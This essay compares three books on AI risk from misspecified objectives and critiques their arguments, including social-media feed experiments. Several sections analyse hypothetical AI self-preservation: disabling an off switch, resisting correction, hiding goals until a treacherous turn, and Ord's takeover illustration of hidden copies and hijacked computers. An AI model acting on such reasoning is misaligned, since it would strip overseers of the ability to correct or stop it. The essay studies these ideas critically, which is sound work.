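# AI risk from wrong objectives in Human Compatible, The Precipice and The Alignment Problem

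## The three books and the argument they inherited

*Human Compatible*, *The Precipice* and *The Alignment Problem* were published for general readers between October 2019 and October 2020. Their authors, a computer scientist, a philosopher and a technology writer, trace much of the danger in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to one kind of mistake. People give a machine an objective that leaves out part of what they want, and the machine is capable enough for the omission to matter. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about this worry in 1960, and before the three books appeared it was already a premise of a more dramatic argument, that an AI able to improve itself would quickly become overwhelmingly powerful. The books make the premise about objectives central and give the rest of that argument a smaller role.

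### The books

Stuart Russell's book appeared first, on October 8, 2019. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) was therefore criticizing a field he had helped to teach. Three opening chapters introduce intelligence and the likely progress of AI, and a fourth covers misuse by people. The other six concern AI that escapes human control, including machines too capable to manage, researchers' disagreement over whether to worry, and Russell's plan for building them differently. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of January 2020, a blogger could imagine a parent reading the book and nodding along, and credited Russell's habit of starting from familiar systems such as Facebook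 and self-driving cars.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) followed in Britain on March 5, 2020. Ord is a moral philosopher at Oxford who worked on global health and poverty before turning to the long-term future. His book is about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse with no recovery or a lasting dystopia. It covers AI alongside other risks such as nuclear war, climate change, engineered diseases and asteroids. AI takes up only about thirteen of some 480 pages, plus an entry in a table of risk estimates, but Ord names AI and biotechnology as risks that may be much greater this century than the familiar ones. He wrote for a wide readership and moved the technical qualifications into endnotes and appendices.

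Brian Christian, a technology writer, published *The Alignment Problem* on October 6, 2020. He told Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, that the book draws on four years of research and about a hundred interviews with researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn rules from data. Its title is the field's name for the problem of making sure that AI models capture human norms and values, understand what people mean, and do what people want. Most of the book covers systems already in use or in the laboratory. The first of its three parts is about representation, fairness and transparency, and the book devotes a smaller share of its pages to catastrophe than either of the other two books does.

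The three books drew on overlapping people and ideas. Ord held a post at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded at Oxford, and appears in Christian's book, *The Alignment Problem*. That book also includes Russell's praise for Christian. The books' shared diagnosis is therefore weaker evidence than three independent discoveries would be.

### Objectives, rewards and optimization

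An *objective* is the goal people build or train a system to achieve, which can be a score to raise or lower. For example, a route planner's only objective might be to minimize travel time. It lists possible routes, estimates how long each will take, and returns the one with the lowest estimate. *Optimization* is this search for the option with the best score.

The result usually suits the driver. But suppose one route takes 30 minutes and another takes 29 and costs a $20 toll. The planner picks the toll road, and would do so even if the toll were $200, because tolls don't count in its comparison. Neither does ice on a mountain pass or children leaving a school. The program works as written, but it has a *misspecified objective*, one that differs from what its designers want, usually because it omits something they value.

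The omission does more harm when the search is more thorough. A route planner that compares three main roads cannot come up with anything very strange. One that searches every farm track and private drive in the county will find a route that saves four seconds and is dreadful in every other respect, if such a route exists, so improving the program leaves the driver worse off.

Designers can also leave a planner to learn by trial and error. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries things and earns points, and training adjusts it so that behavior that earned more points becomes more frequent. The rule that assigns the points is the *reward function*. Here it might be minus one point for each minute on the road. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, note that such systems typically learn to maximize expected reward, which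 means the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each is. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes nine days in ten and 60 minutes on the tenth, while another always takes 25. The averages are

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 minutes, against 25.

The learner settles on the first route. Someone with a flight to catch would take the second, but reliability earned no points.

Designers write the reward function, but training produces the behavior. A trained system's *learned goal*, the goal it actually pursues, may therefore differ from the training objective even when the designers chose that objective well. For example, a planner trained only in a city where the highway was always fastest may have learned to take the highway rather than to save time, since both would have earned the same points.

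### Wiener's warning

Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw the problem with objectives in machines that were simple by today's standards. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He then imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. His gravest example was a machine that learns to conduct a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would leave no one alive. Wiener warned that if the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival.

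Wiener compared this to stories about wishes. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener wrote that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to intervene, they must make sure before starting it that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want and not a showy imitation of it.

The warning applies even to machines no more intelligent than their makers. Wiener thought that speed alone could be enough, because people might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished, too late to prevent the damage from a wrong purpose. This does not explain why correction would be late, or impossible, for a machine whose makers are watching it closely. An explanation for that came from the other line of thought.

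### The argument from Good to Bostrom

The mathematician Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) includes the remark in a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The best-known explanation of how machines could overtake people came from the statistician I. J. Good, in the passage to which Burden et al. trace the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

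*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Bostrom worked out what might happen if it was not. His *Superintelligence* (2014) is long and branching, and two readers have laid out its central argument premise by premise: Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, and the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). With Good's mechanism at the start, it goes roughly like this:

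1. People build a machine that is able to improve machines, including itself.
2. Each improvement makes the next one easier, so ability rises fast, until the machine is much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field.
3. The first system to get there has a decisive lead over every rival and can shape the future alone.
4. Its final goal, the thing it seeks for its own sake, may be indifferent to people, because high intelligence does not bring benevolent goals with it.
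5. Almost any final goal gives it the same *instrumental goals*, things worth having because they help with nearly everything, such as more resources and protection from being switched off.
6. Human bodies consist of usable matter, and human lives depend on a great deal more of it. The system would have both the power and a reason to take these, and people could die out.

The fourth step, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, claims only that intelligence and final goals are independent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Readers often take the thesis to be stronger than this. Quillette (2024), for example, glosses "orthogonal" as "at variance with" humanity's goals. The argument introduces conflict at the fifth step, through competition for resources. The Singularity Institute,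 an early research group, used the heading "Indifference, Not Malice" for this point.

The summaries also differ on how strong the argument's conclusion is. Philosophical Disquisitions concludes that doom "could" follow, Betz that it is a "plausible" default outcome, and Quillette that it is very likely. The six steps support only the weakest of these conclusions. Showing that a machine could have almost any goal does not show how often real engineers, who choose and test what they build, would produce a machine with a lethal one.

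Bostrom anticipated the reply about testing. He argued that a capable system with bad goals would behave well during tests, because good behavior is the way to get released. He called the later change of conduct a treacherous turn. The blogger at Philosophical Disquisitions granted that this was conceivable but pointed out that if safe and unsafe machines would both behave well, no amount of good behavior could show whether a machine was safe. In 2014 there was little beyond thought experiments to answer this with.

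### What the three authors changed

Wrong objectives appear throughout this older literature. By Muehlhauser's account, Good paired the intelligence explosion with the need for human-friendly goals as early as 1959. In Bostrom's most famous example, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. As Burden et al. retell it, changing the order to "make one million paperclips and stop" does not solve the problem. The machine can never be certain of its count, so it keeps counting and converts the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

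Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave a less outlandish example that shows how the problem can stay hidden. He imagined an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do that only by being useful, so it answers questions, is good company and makes money. Each upgrade pleases the sponsor more. Then it becomes able to see that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more fully and reliably. The goal itself has not changed. As with the route planner, a wider search has found an option that satisfies the objective and nothing else. This requires no malice and, at first, no deception.

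The books of 2019 and 2020 changed what a reader has to accept before taking this older idea seriously. Bostrom presents an intelligence explosion and a single dominant machine before he reaches the problem with goals. Russell starts with the practice of giving machines fixed objectives, which he calls the standard model, and with products that already follow such objectives too literally. Slate Star Codex observed that Russell was defending a much weaker claim than Bostrom's, one that didn't include a very fast takeoff, and that "singleton", Bostrom's word for a sole dominant power, is missing from Russell's index. Russell and Ord still treated an intelligence explosion as possible.

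Dropping the fast rise and the decisive lead leaves a weaker claim that is easier to defend, but those steps explained why people could not simply notice a bad objective and fix it. Without them, the argument needs another explanation. It might be that the machines act too fast, as Wiener argued, that people come to depend on too many of them to switch them off, or that the machines resist correction. Burden et al. judge that sudden progress was never strictly necessary to the case, since other writers have sketched disasters that build up gradually.

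### The points in dispute

The argument then depends largely on whether a machine that understands people would still harm them. Bostrom's AI could know that the sponsor would hate the electrodes. Some critics doubt that a machine this obtuse could count as intelligent. Defenders answer that a machine can know what people want without being built to care about it.

Trained systems may also learn goals that differ from their training objective. If this happens regularly, writing a better objective would solve only part of the problem, and stories about machines that follow instructions literally may describe the wrong failure.

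Russell proposes leaving the machine unsure of what people want, so that it has a reason to ask them and to let them stop it. Whether this works depends on what the machine can learn from human behavior and whether it still defers to people once it has learned a great deal.

If AI's abilities grow slowly, small failures may come first, and engineers can learn from them. A sudden rise, through self-improvement or otherwise, could leave no room for a second attempt. Someone who accepts that every step in the argument is possible still has to decide how likely the whole sequence is. Ord estimated that probability, and this is where his critics have objected most.

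## Human Compatible: the danger of machines with fixed objectives

In outline, Russell's case goes like this:

1. Engineers build AI systems to achieve a fixed objective that people supply.
2. Outside games and laboratories, people cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective leaves things out.
3. A machine that optimizes such an objective gives up the things it leaves out whenever doing so improves the score.
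4. Almost any objective also gives a capable machine a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its instructions.
5. Machines are becoming more capable, and people are letting them act on more of the world.

If all five hold, people who carry on this way will eventually build a machine that does enormous harm and cannot be stopped. Russell concludes that engineers should change the method. He separately proposes building machines that are unsure what people want, but his argument about the danger could be right even if that proposal doesn't work.

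### The standard model

Russell had worked on AI for decades before he came to see the field's method as the problem. The 1994 edition of his textbook had a section on what would happen if the field succeeded, which he called "a little equivocal" on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). Around 2013 he decided that researchers had copied their idea of intelligence from people. A person is intelligent if their actions achieve their goals, and researchers applied the same definition to machines, even though a machine has no goals until somebody supplies them.

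In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes how AI and several other fields share this standard model. Route planners and other search programs look for the sequence of actions that reaches a goal while minimizing a cost function. Reinforcement learning systems maximize reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. Control engineers write a cost function, typically for how far a system strays from ideal behavior, and design a controller that keeps it low. Statisticians minimize expected loss, the average penalty for being wrong. Economists maximize the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. In every case the objective comes from outside, and nothing in the method checks whether it is the right one. The closest to an exception that Russell could think of was the economics of employment, which studies how an employer gets useful work out of someone who would rather be doing something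 else.

A fixed objective works when it can cover everything that matters. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, had a complete objective because the only thing people care about in a game of Go is who wins. The objective of getting to the airport is incomplete for a self-driving car, because its passenger may get a call saying that their child is in the emergency room, or may already have missed the last flight. A human driver would understand that the trip was part of a larger plan, but a car built on the standard model would aim only to reach the airport. Russell says a fixed objective is acceptable only if people can specify everything they care about within the machine's "scope of action", meaning everything it can affect. An objective that is good enough for a weak machine can therefore be dangerous in a stronger one.

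When a system misbehaves, engineers rewrite its reward function and train it again. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that this method "works when machines are stupid", since people can reset them. With a machine more intelligent than people, he said, a wrong objective would set up something like a chess match between it and humanity, which humanity would lose. He therefore has to explain why the machine would oppose people.

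### Gorillas and King Midas

*Human Compatible* explains this danger through two comparisons, one of which is with gorillas. Whether gorillas survive depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. The gorilla problem is whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Rohin Shah, a researcher who summarized the book for the *Alignment Newsletter*, points out that the comparison is imperfect, since gorillas did not get to design people. People will design the machines, so they could avoid the gorillas' position if the design were sound. The comparison shows why they need a good argument for the design before they build it, but it gives no reason to expect the machines to be hostile.

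Russell thinks no such argument exists yet because of the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and the wish came true exactly as he had worded it, so his food and his daughter turned to gold too. Russell says this is why the third wish in genie stories is always to undo the first two. He thinks machines could take control of the world in the same way, by pursuing objectives that people had put into them, without being conscious or developing goals of their own.

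### Fetching the coffee

Midas would have been fine if he could have taken back his wish. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book, Russell reports that perhaps the most common response among AI researchers is that people can always switch the machine off. His reply, which Shah gives as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", became the book's best-known line.

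Some invented numbers show how the reasoning works. A robot scores one point if it delivers a cup of coffee and nothing otherwise. Left alone, it succeeds 95 times in 100. But there is one chance in ten that somebody will switch it off along the way, and this lowers its chance of success to

0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

Suppose the robot can disable its off switch before it leaves. The delay lowers its chance of success by one percentage point, to 0.94, because the café might close. A machine that maximizes its expected score disables the switch anyway. It doesn't need a fear of death or a wish to dominate anyone to do this. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal that follows from its goal of fetching the coffee.

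The same calculation gives the robot other instrumental goals. Getting money for a taxi would make the coffee a little more likely to arrive, as would getting a second robot in case the first breaks down, and the objective doesn't penalize either. The robot also has a reason to stop its owner from changing the order to tea, since it would then deliver no coffee. Russell says that such subgoals come with "any objective we do build in", which is slightly too strong. A machine whose objective was to be switched off and a machine that was certain to finish before anyone could interfere would be exceptions.

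The derivation also requires that the machine can foresee being switched off, has some means of preventing it, and gains more than it loses by doing so. A kitchen coffee maker meets none of these conditions. Designers could also deduct half a point whenever the robot touches its switch, which is far more than the 0.085 it stands to gain. It would then leave the switch alone, but it might lock the door to the room where its owner is sitting, unless the designers had penalized that as well. A list of forbidden acts is part of the objective and can be incomplete like the rest of it.

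All three conditions become easier to meet as machines become more capable, so Russell thinks the danger grows with ability. A better planner foresees more and has more options. Russell compares switching off a superintelligent machine to beating AlphaGo by "just" putting stones on the right squares. In Russell's picture of the future, as Slate Star Codex describes it, nearly everyone uses thousands of AIs for nearly everything, and confining them all to boxes is no more plausible than confining electricity. People in that world could find it impossible to switch off even a system that did not resist.

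### How one omission can ruin everything

Being unable to correct a machine would matter much less if a slightly wrong objective did only slight harm. But Russell told the Future of Life Institute that systems with the wrong objective "could have arbitrarily bad consequences", and this is literally true in at least one mathematical model.

A machine divides ten units of a resource between two things, *a* and *b*. People value both, and the true value of a division is ln *a* + ln *b*. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as a quantity grows and falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero, so the formula describes two things that people cannot do without, such as food and water. The designers forget *b* and tell the machine to maximize ln *a*.

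| *a* | *b* | Machine's score, ln *a* | True value, ln *a* + ln *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

The even split is best for people. Moving from there to (9.9, 0.1) raises the machine's score from 1.61 to 2.29, while the true value falls from 3.22 to about zero. The last step is the worst trade, since it raises the machine's score by about 0.01 and lowers the true value by 4.6. That loss grows without limit as *b* nears zero. A less thorough optimizer might have stopped at (9, 1), where the true value is still about two-thirds of what it was at the even split.

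Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who worked at the Berkeley research center that Russell founded, proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about a set of attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot's objective counts only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps improving its score for as long as it can. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

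If the process converges, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to improve an attribute the objective includes, and score higher, so the process would not have converged.

Reaching the floor can be harmless if the floor is high. For the person to end up below any chosen level of well-being, the model needs two further conditions. First, the floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough. Second, extreme trades must be bad ones, meaning that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level (the mathematical term is compactness). Diminishing returns are the usual reason the second condition holds. Both conditions hold in the table, where ln *b* has no floor and the machine's score can never pass ln 10, about 2.30.

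They can easily fail. If the true value were √*a* + √*b*, the machine would still take everything from *b*, but the total would fall only from 4.47 to 3.16, a loss of 29 percent. Whether an omission is ruinous therefore depends on whether people could manage without the thing omitted. They could manage with a route planner that ignores tolls. Russell's conclusion requires machines whose scope of action is so wide that their objectives leave out some things people can't live without.

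Early results give little warning that an objective is incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system that people want to earn advertising money, encourage good conversations, offer variety and keep the community healthy. The designers include only the first two in the objective because they are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off, and then drops below where it started, as the system keeps taking attention away from the other two.

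The model also shows two ways to avoid this outcome. If the robot leaves every uncounted attribute exactly as it found it, a higher score always means a better outcome, but it is hard to tell a machine to leave alone many things that nobody has listed. The other way is to keep changing the objective. At (7, 3) in the example, an extra unit of *b* is worth about 1/3 and an extra unit of *a* about 1/7, so a person who checks at that point should tell the machine to work on *b* instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular changes of this kind make people better off, provided that the robot wastes nothing and doesn't alter the world faster than they can respond.

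This is close to what engineers already do, and it is the best reply to the claim that fixed objectives must end in disaster. But the proof assumes that the robot never hinders the person who is changing its objective, and the coffee argument gives a reason to doubt that assumption. The two arguments therefore depend on each other, because omissions from an objective are ruinous if people can't correct them, and those omissions are what make a machine that resists correction dangerous.

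Besides leaving something out of an objective, designers can make the mistake of rewarding something that is useful only as a step toward the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines this mistake. Suppose a machine earns 100 points for opening a vault and then has to wait about 100 turns for another, so it averages roughly one point per turn. To encourage it to find the key, its designers also give it five points for every turn it holds the key. The machine now does best by picking up the key and standing still forever. The paper's theorem covers an example with this structure, in which a reward for the means one-twentieth the size of the main prize is enough to keep the machine from ever pursuing the goal. A machine can therefore acquire an instrumental goal from its reward function as well as from its planning.

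### Whether feeds change their readers

Social media is Russell's main example of wrong objectives already doing harm on a large scale. Companies design feeds to maximize clicks, which bring in money. Russell told the Future of Life Institute's interviewer that the algorithms are "trying to turn you into predictable clickers". By choosing what a person sees, they gradually shift that person's preferences toward one end of the political spectrum, where clicks are apparently easier to predict. In the article drawn from the book, he attributed "disastrous consequences for democratic systems" to this.

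The first claim is that engagement (clicks, replies, viewing time and so on) is a poor objective because people engage with things they would rather not see. The second is that the system changes what people want. A feed full of posts that its readers dislike would be evidence for the first claim even if nobody's politics had changed.

The evidence on engagement is fairly good. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. It collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person first and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about all of them in mixed order. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much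 tweets typically differ from one another), and its political tweets expressed more hostility toward the other side, by 0.24. Users valued the algorithm's political tweets less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations, yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

This is a misspecified objective in ordinary use, though the damage is modest. Across all kinds of tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. Russell's center at Berkeley funded the study. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared, along with hostility toward the reader's own side. Users' stated preferences are therefore an incomplete objective too.

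The claim about changing people is harder to test, because researchers must give similar people different feeds and wait. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this during the 2020 US election with help from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and reported the results in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Some kept the usual algorithm and others got a chronological feed.

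The change cut the time people spent on the platforms by about a fifth. People on the algorithmic feed spent 73 percent more time there each day than the average US user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. But after three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

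People on the chronological feed also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that Meta's algorithm pushes down sources that repeatedly share misinformation. Meta was already optimizing for more than clicks, so the experiment did not test the pure click-maximizer that Russell described.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, intervened more directly. In the summer of 2024, they used a browser extension to re-order the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). After three days of ordinary use, some people spent a week seeing far fewer posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic norms, while others saw more. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), feelings toward the other party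 rose by 2.1 points in the group that saw fewer and fell by 2.5 in the group that saw more, each compared with people whose feeds stayed the same. The researchers equate this with about three years of the recent growth in hostility between Americans of different parties. The experiment shows that the content of a feed can change how people feel, but the researchers chose that content, so it doesn't show that X's own algorithm was having this effect.

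The best evidence on a real algorithm comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in February 2026. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Unlike the Meta researchers, they could also study people who had not already been using the algorithm, about 1,200 of the total. When these people switched to the algorithmic feed, their views became more conservative. For example, 25 percent of those who switched called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, against 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on people who were already using it.

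Gauthier and colleagues' explanation for this lopsided result is that the algorithm showed people more posts from conservative activists, some people began to follow those accounts, and the accounts stayed in their feeds whatever the setting. If so, Meta's experiment may have found no effect because it began after the algorithm had changed which accounts people followed. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

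This supports part of what Russell said. A feed changed people's opinions, and the change seems to have lasted. But opinions moved in one direction, mainly among Republicans and independents, rather than toward both extremes, and the experiment found no effect on party loyalty or hostility between the parties. It also does not show whether the algorithm favored conservative posts because they were engaging or because of some other choice by the company.

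None of these experiments reported whether users had become easier to predict, which is central to Russell's account. There is also reason to doubt that account. Milli and colleagues describe Twitter's algorithm of April 2023 as predicting whether a user would engage with a particular tweet. A system trained only to do that is not rewarded for making the user more predictable next month. It would have to be rewarded for later clicks, as a reinforcement learning system can be. Companies might provide that reward indirectly, since they compare versions of an algorithm and keep those that bring users back. A version that happened to change users' tastes could do best in such a comparison without anyone intending the change.

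But then the reshaping would have to increase engagement, and Piccardi and colleagues, in the one experiment that bears on this, found little sign that it does. Changing how much hostile material people saw had no significant effect on how often they visited, reposted or liked. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts in general got more than other posts.

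### Crying wolf

In January 2020, before any of these experiments had appeared, Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Slate Star Codex, worried in a review that this part of the book could make later warnings about superintelligence less credible. He had read studies suggesting that YouTube's algorithm did not radicalize viewers, and he thought the press had also exaggerated the threats from faked videos and biased algorithms. He thought Russell had included most of the necessary qualifications, but that only a careful reader would notice them. Alexander imagined a skeptic in 2040 asking why anyone should believe AI scientists about superintelligence when they had once panicked about fake videos. He compared this skeptic to people who dismiss global warming because climatologists supposedly once predicted global cooling, but he thought the AI skeptic might have a point.

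Alexander answered, half-jokingly, that the public hardly ever punishes people for having been wrong, so Russell's approach was probably "a brilliant rhetorical strategy with no downsides". It still made Alexander uneasy. In the first comment under the review, Zack M. Davis gave a reason for unease unrelated to reputation. Readers combine what an author tells them with everything else they know, and they can do this properly only if the author reports the evidence he or she actually found convincing.

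Russell could give a stronger reply than Alexander's, because none of the five steps involves social media. If every social media feed turned out to be harmless, the coffee calculation and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would be unaffected. Alexander made the related point that an extreme forecast about the distant future can be easier to defend than a mild claim about the present that the evidence rules out.

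Still, when Russell offers an example as proof that the problem has already arrived, he invites readers to judge his argument by it. Evidence since 2020 gives him somewhat more support, because X's feed did change opinions, and Alexander's doubts about feeds now look too sweeping. The claim about "predictable clickers" remains a conjecture. Russell would do better with the more modest claim that Twitter's algorithm got people to spend more time on the site while showing them political posts that they valued less.

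## The Precipice: from a flawed reward function to loss of control

In the AI chapter of *The Precipice* (pages 137 to 149), Ord starts his argument by observing that people can choose among a great many futures while chimpanzees and blackbirds cannot, a difference he attributes to human mental abilities. If researchers built machines that surpassed people in almost every domain, people would no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth. Ord writes that without "a very good plan to keep control", people should expect to lose their place as the most powerful beings too.

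This is close to Russell's gorilla problem, and Bostrom opened his chapter on the powers of a superintelligence with a similar claim. In *Superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers*, an online reading group's discussion of that chapter, one participant asked why human success should be credited to general intelligence, when it might come from a narrower talent for storing and passing on information. The objection has some force against Ord, who elsewhere in his book also credits language and cooperation. People 10,000 years ago were probably about as clever as people are now, but they had almost none of today's power. An AI would therefore have to overpower a civilization, with its states and armies, and being cleverer than any one person might not be enough. Ord can reply that a machine better than people at almost everything would also be better at persuading and cooperating, though a machine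 that was brilliant only at mathematics would not fit that description.

### A flawed copy of human values

Ord doesn't find it alarming in itself that machines could become more intelligent than people, since people might build machines that always obey them or that share their goals. To explain why researchers find both difficult, he describes how they were training AI at the time. He thought one leading route to general AI combined reinforcement learning with deep learning, in which large neural networks learn patterns from data. His evidence came from games. In 2015 a single algorithm learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the score and the pixels on the screen. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero went from novice to grandmaster at chess in four hours, and the same algorithm far surpassed every human at Go within eight hours.

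Ord called the Atari players a "proof of concept for artificial general agents". That was generous, because an Atari game allows few moves and always shows the score. Outside games, somebody has to define the score, and Ord thinks the problems begin with that step.

Human values are too complex and subtle for designers to write into a reward function by hand. The machine can instead infer one from what people do. In Ord's example, a drone watches an expert pilot and learns to penalize flying near obstacles and reward reaching the destination. Say the pilot takes a 12-second detour to avoid a gap between two trees. The drone can infer that avoiding the gap was worth at least 12 seconds, but not how much more. If the pilot never flew near a crowd, the drone learns nothing about crowds. Human values as a whole are far harder to infer. People also disagree, change their minds and are often unsure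 what they value, and nobody has settled how to combine their values into one reward function.

Ord concludes that any near-term attempt would produce "only a flawed copy" of human values, with important parts missing. Like Russell, he expects the omissions to matter more as systems become more capable. He illustrates the result with the shallow contentment of *Brave New World* and with "With Folded Hands", a story in which robots protect people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do. This is close to his best case, because it assumes that the designers were trying to get human values right. Others may build systems to win wars or make money, with little thought for ethics.

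### Hiding until it is too late

Ord then argues, as Russell does with the coffee robot, that an agent that maximizes reward will gather resources and resist being shut down or corrected. He adds that taking control of the future from humanity would achieve all of this at once. Because people would predictably interfere, the agent also has a reason to hide its aims until people can no longer resist effectively, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

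Hiding pays only if the agent can expect to last. Imagine that an agent has a 5 percent chance of succeeding if it makes its move today. In a year it will be more capable and its chance will be 60 percent, but there is a 20 percent chance that its developers will have retrained it by then. Waiting gives it a

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

chance of success, so it waits. But if the developers replace their models every few months, the agent might have only a 5 percent chance of still running unchanged in a year. Waiting is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and the agent does better to try at once and probably fail. The developers would get a warning. Ord's prediction that people will find out too late therefore requires an agent that expects to survive, or one that expects its successors to share its goals. Ord has since described how the second could happen. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*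 (2026), an interview recorded that July, he suggested that a scheming model which helped to design the next one could preserve its objectives in it.

The argument also depends on maximization. People often settle for something good enough, and a machine that did the same would have much less reason to seize the world once its score was satisfactory. Ord traces the resistance to a "single-minded preference to maximize its reward", so his argument doesn't cover systems without such a preference.

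### Taking power without robots

Ord argues that an AI could take over without robots, and he blames Hollywood and the media for the idea that it would need them. A system that can produce only words, pictures and sounds could entice or coerce people into acting for it. He points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained their power by convincing millions of others to do the fighting.

In Ord's illustration of a takeover, the system first gets access to the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself. It then hijacks millions of poorly secured computers and uses them to obtain money and human helpers. Ord says that hackers and criminals with human-level intelligence have already done all of these things. By this stage the system would be about as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld, and much harder to eliminate. Ord calls the next step, from there to control of humanity,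 "more speculative". He lists several ways it might happen without choosing between them, including new weapons, the manipulation of world leaders, and improvements to the system's own intelligence.

An AI could copy itself, whereas criminals can copy only their software. This advantage makes the comparison with criminals less exact, although a stored copy of a large model would need powerful hardware to run.

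Ord offers the illustration as a lower bound on what is possible, since a real system might exploit weaknesses that people haven't noticed. But the familiar steps take the system only as far as organized crime, and no criminal organization has gone on to rule the world. Hitler and Stalin are also weak evidence for the final step, because they took over existing states and rivals kept them from ruling everyone else. In the podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said that they might have succeeded if they had obtained the most advanced technology of their time before their rivals. This makes a technological lead very important, as it was in Bostrom's argument. The final step would be much harder for an AI that faced equally capable AIs, some of them working for people.

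### Catastrophe without extinction

Ord counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so his illustration could end in one without anyone dying. A machine that held power forever and used it badly would rule out every good future, just as extinction would. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors recovered.

Ord says only that a takeover "could easily be" an existential catastrophe. Humanity's future would depend on how a small number of people had set up the system, and with luck the result might be good or decent. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adopts Ord's definition of existential catastrophe and treats the claim that humanity's disempowerment would be one as a separate premise with its own probability. People who think self-government is an essential part of humanity's potential will count even benevolent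 rule by a machine as a catastrophe, while those who care only about how well lives go may not.

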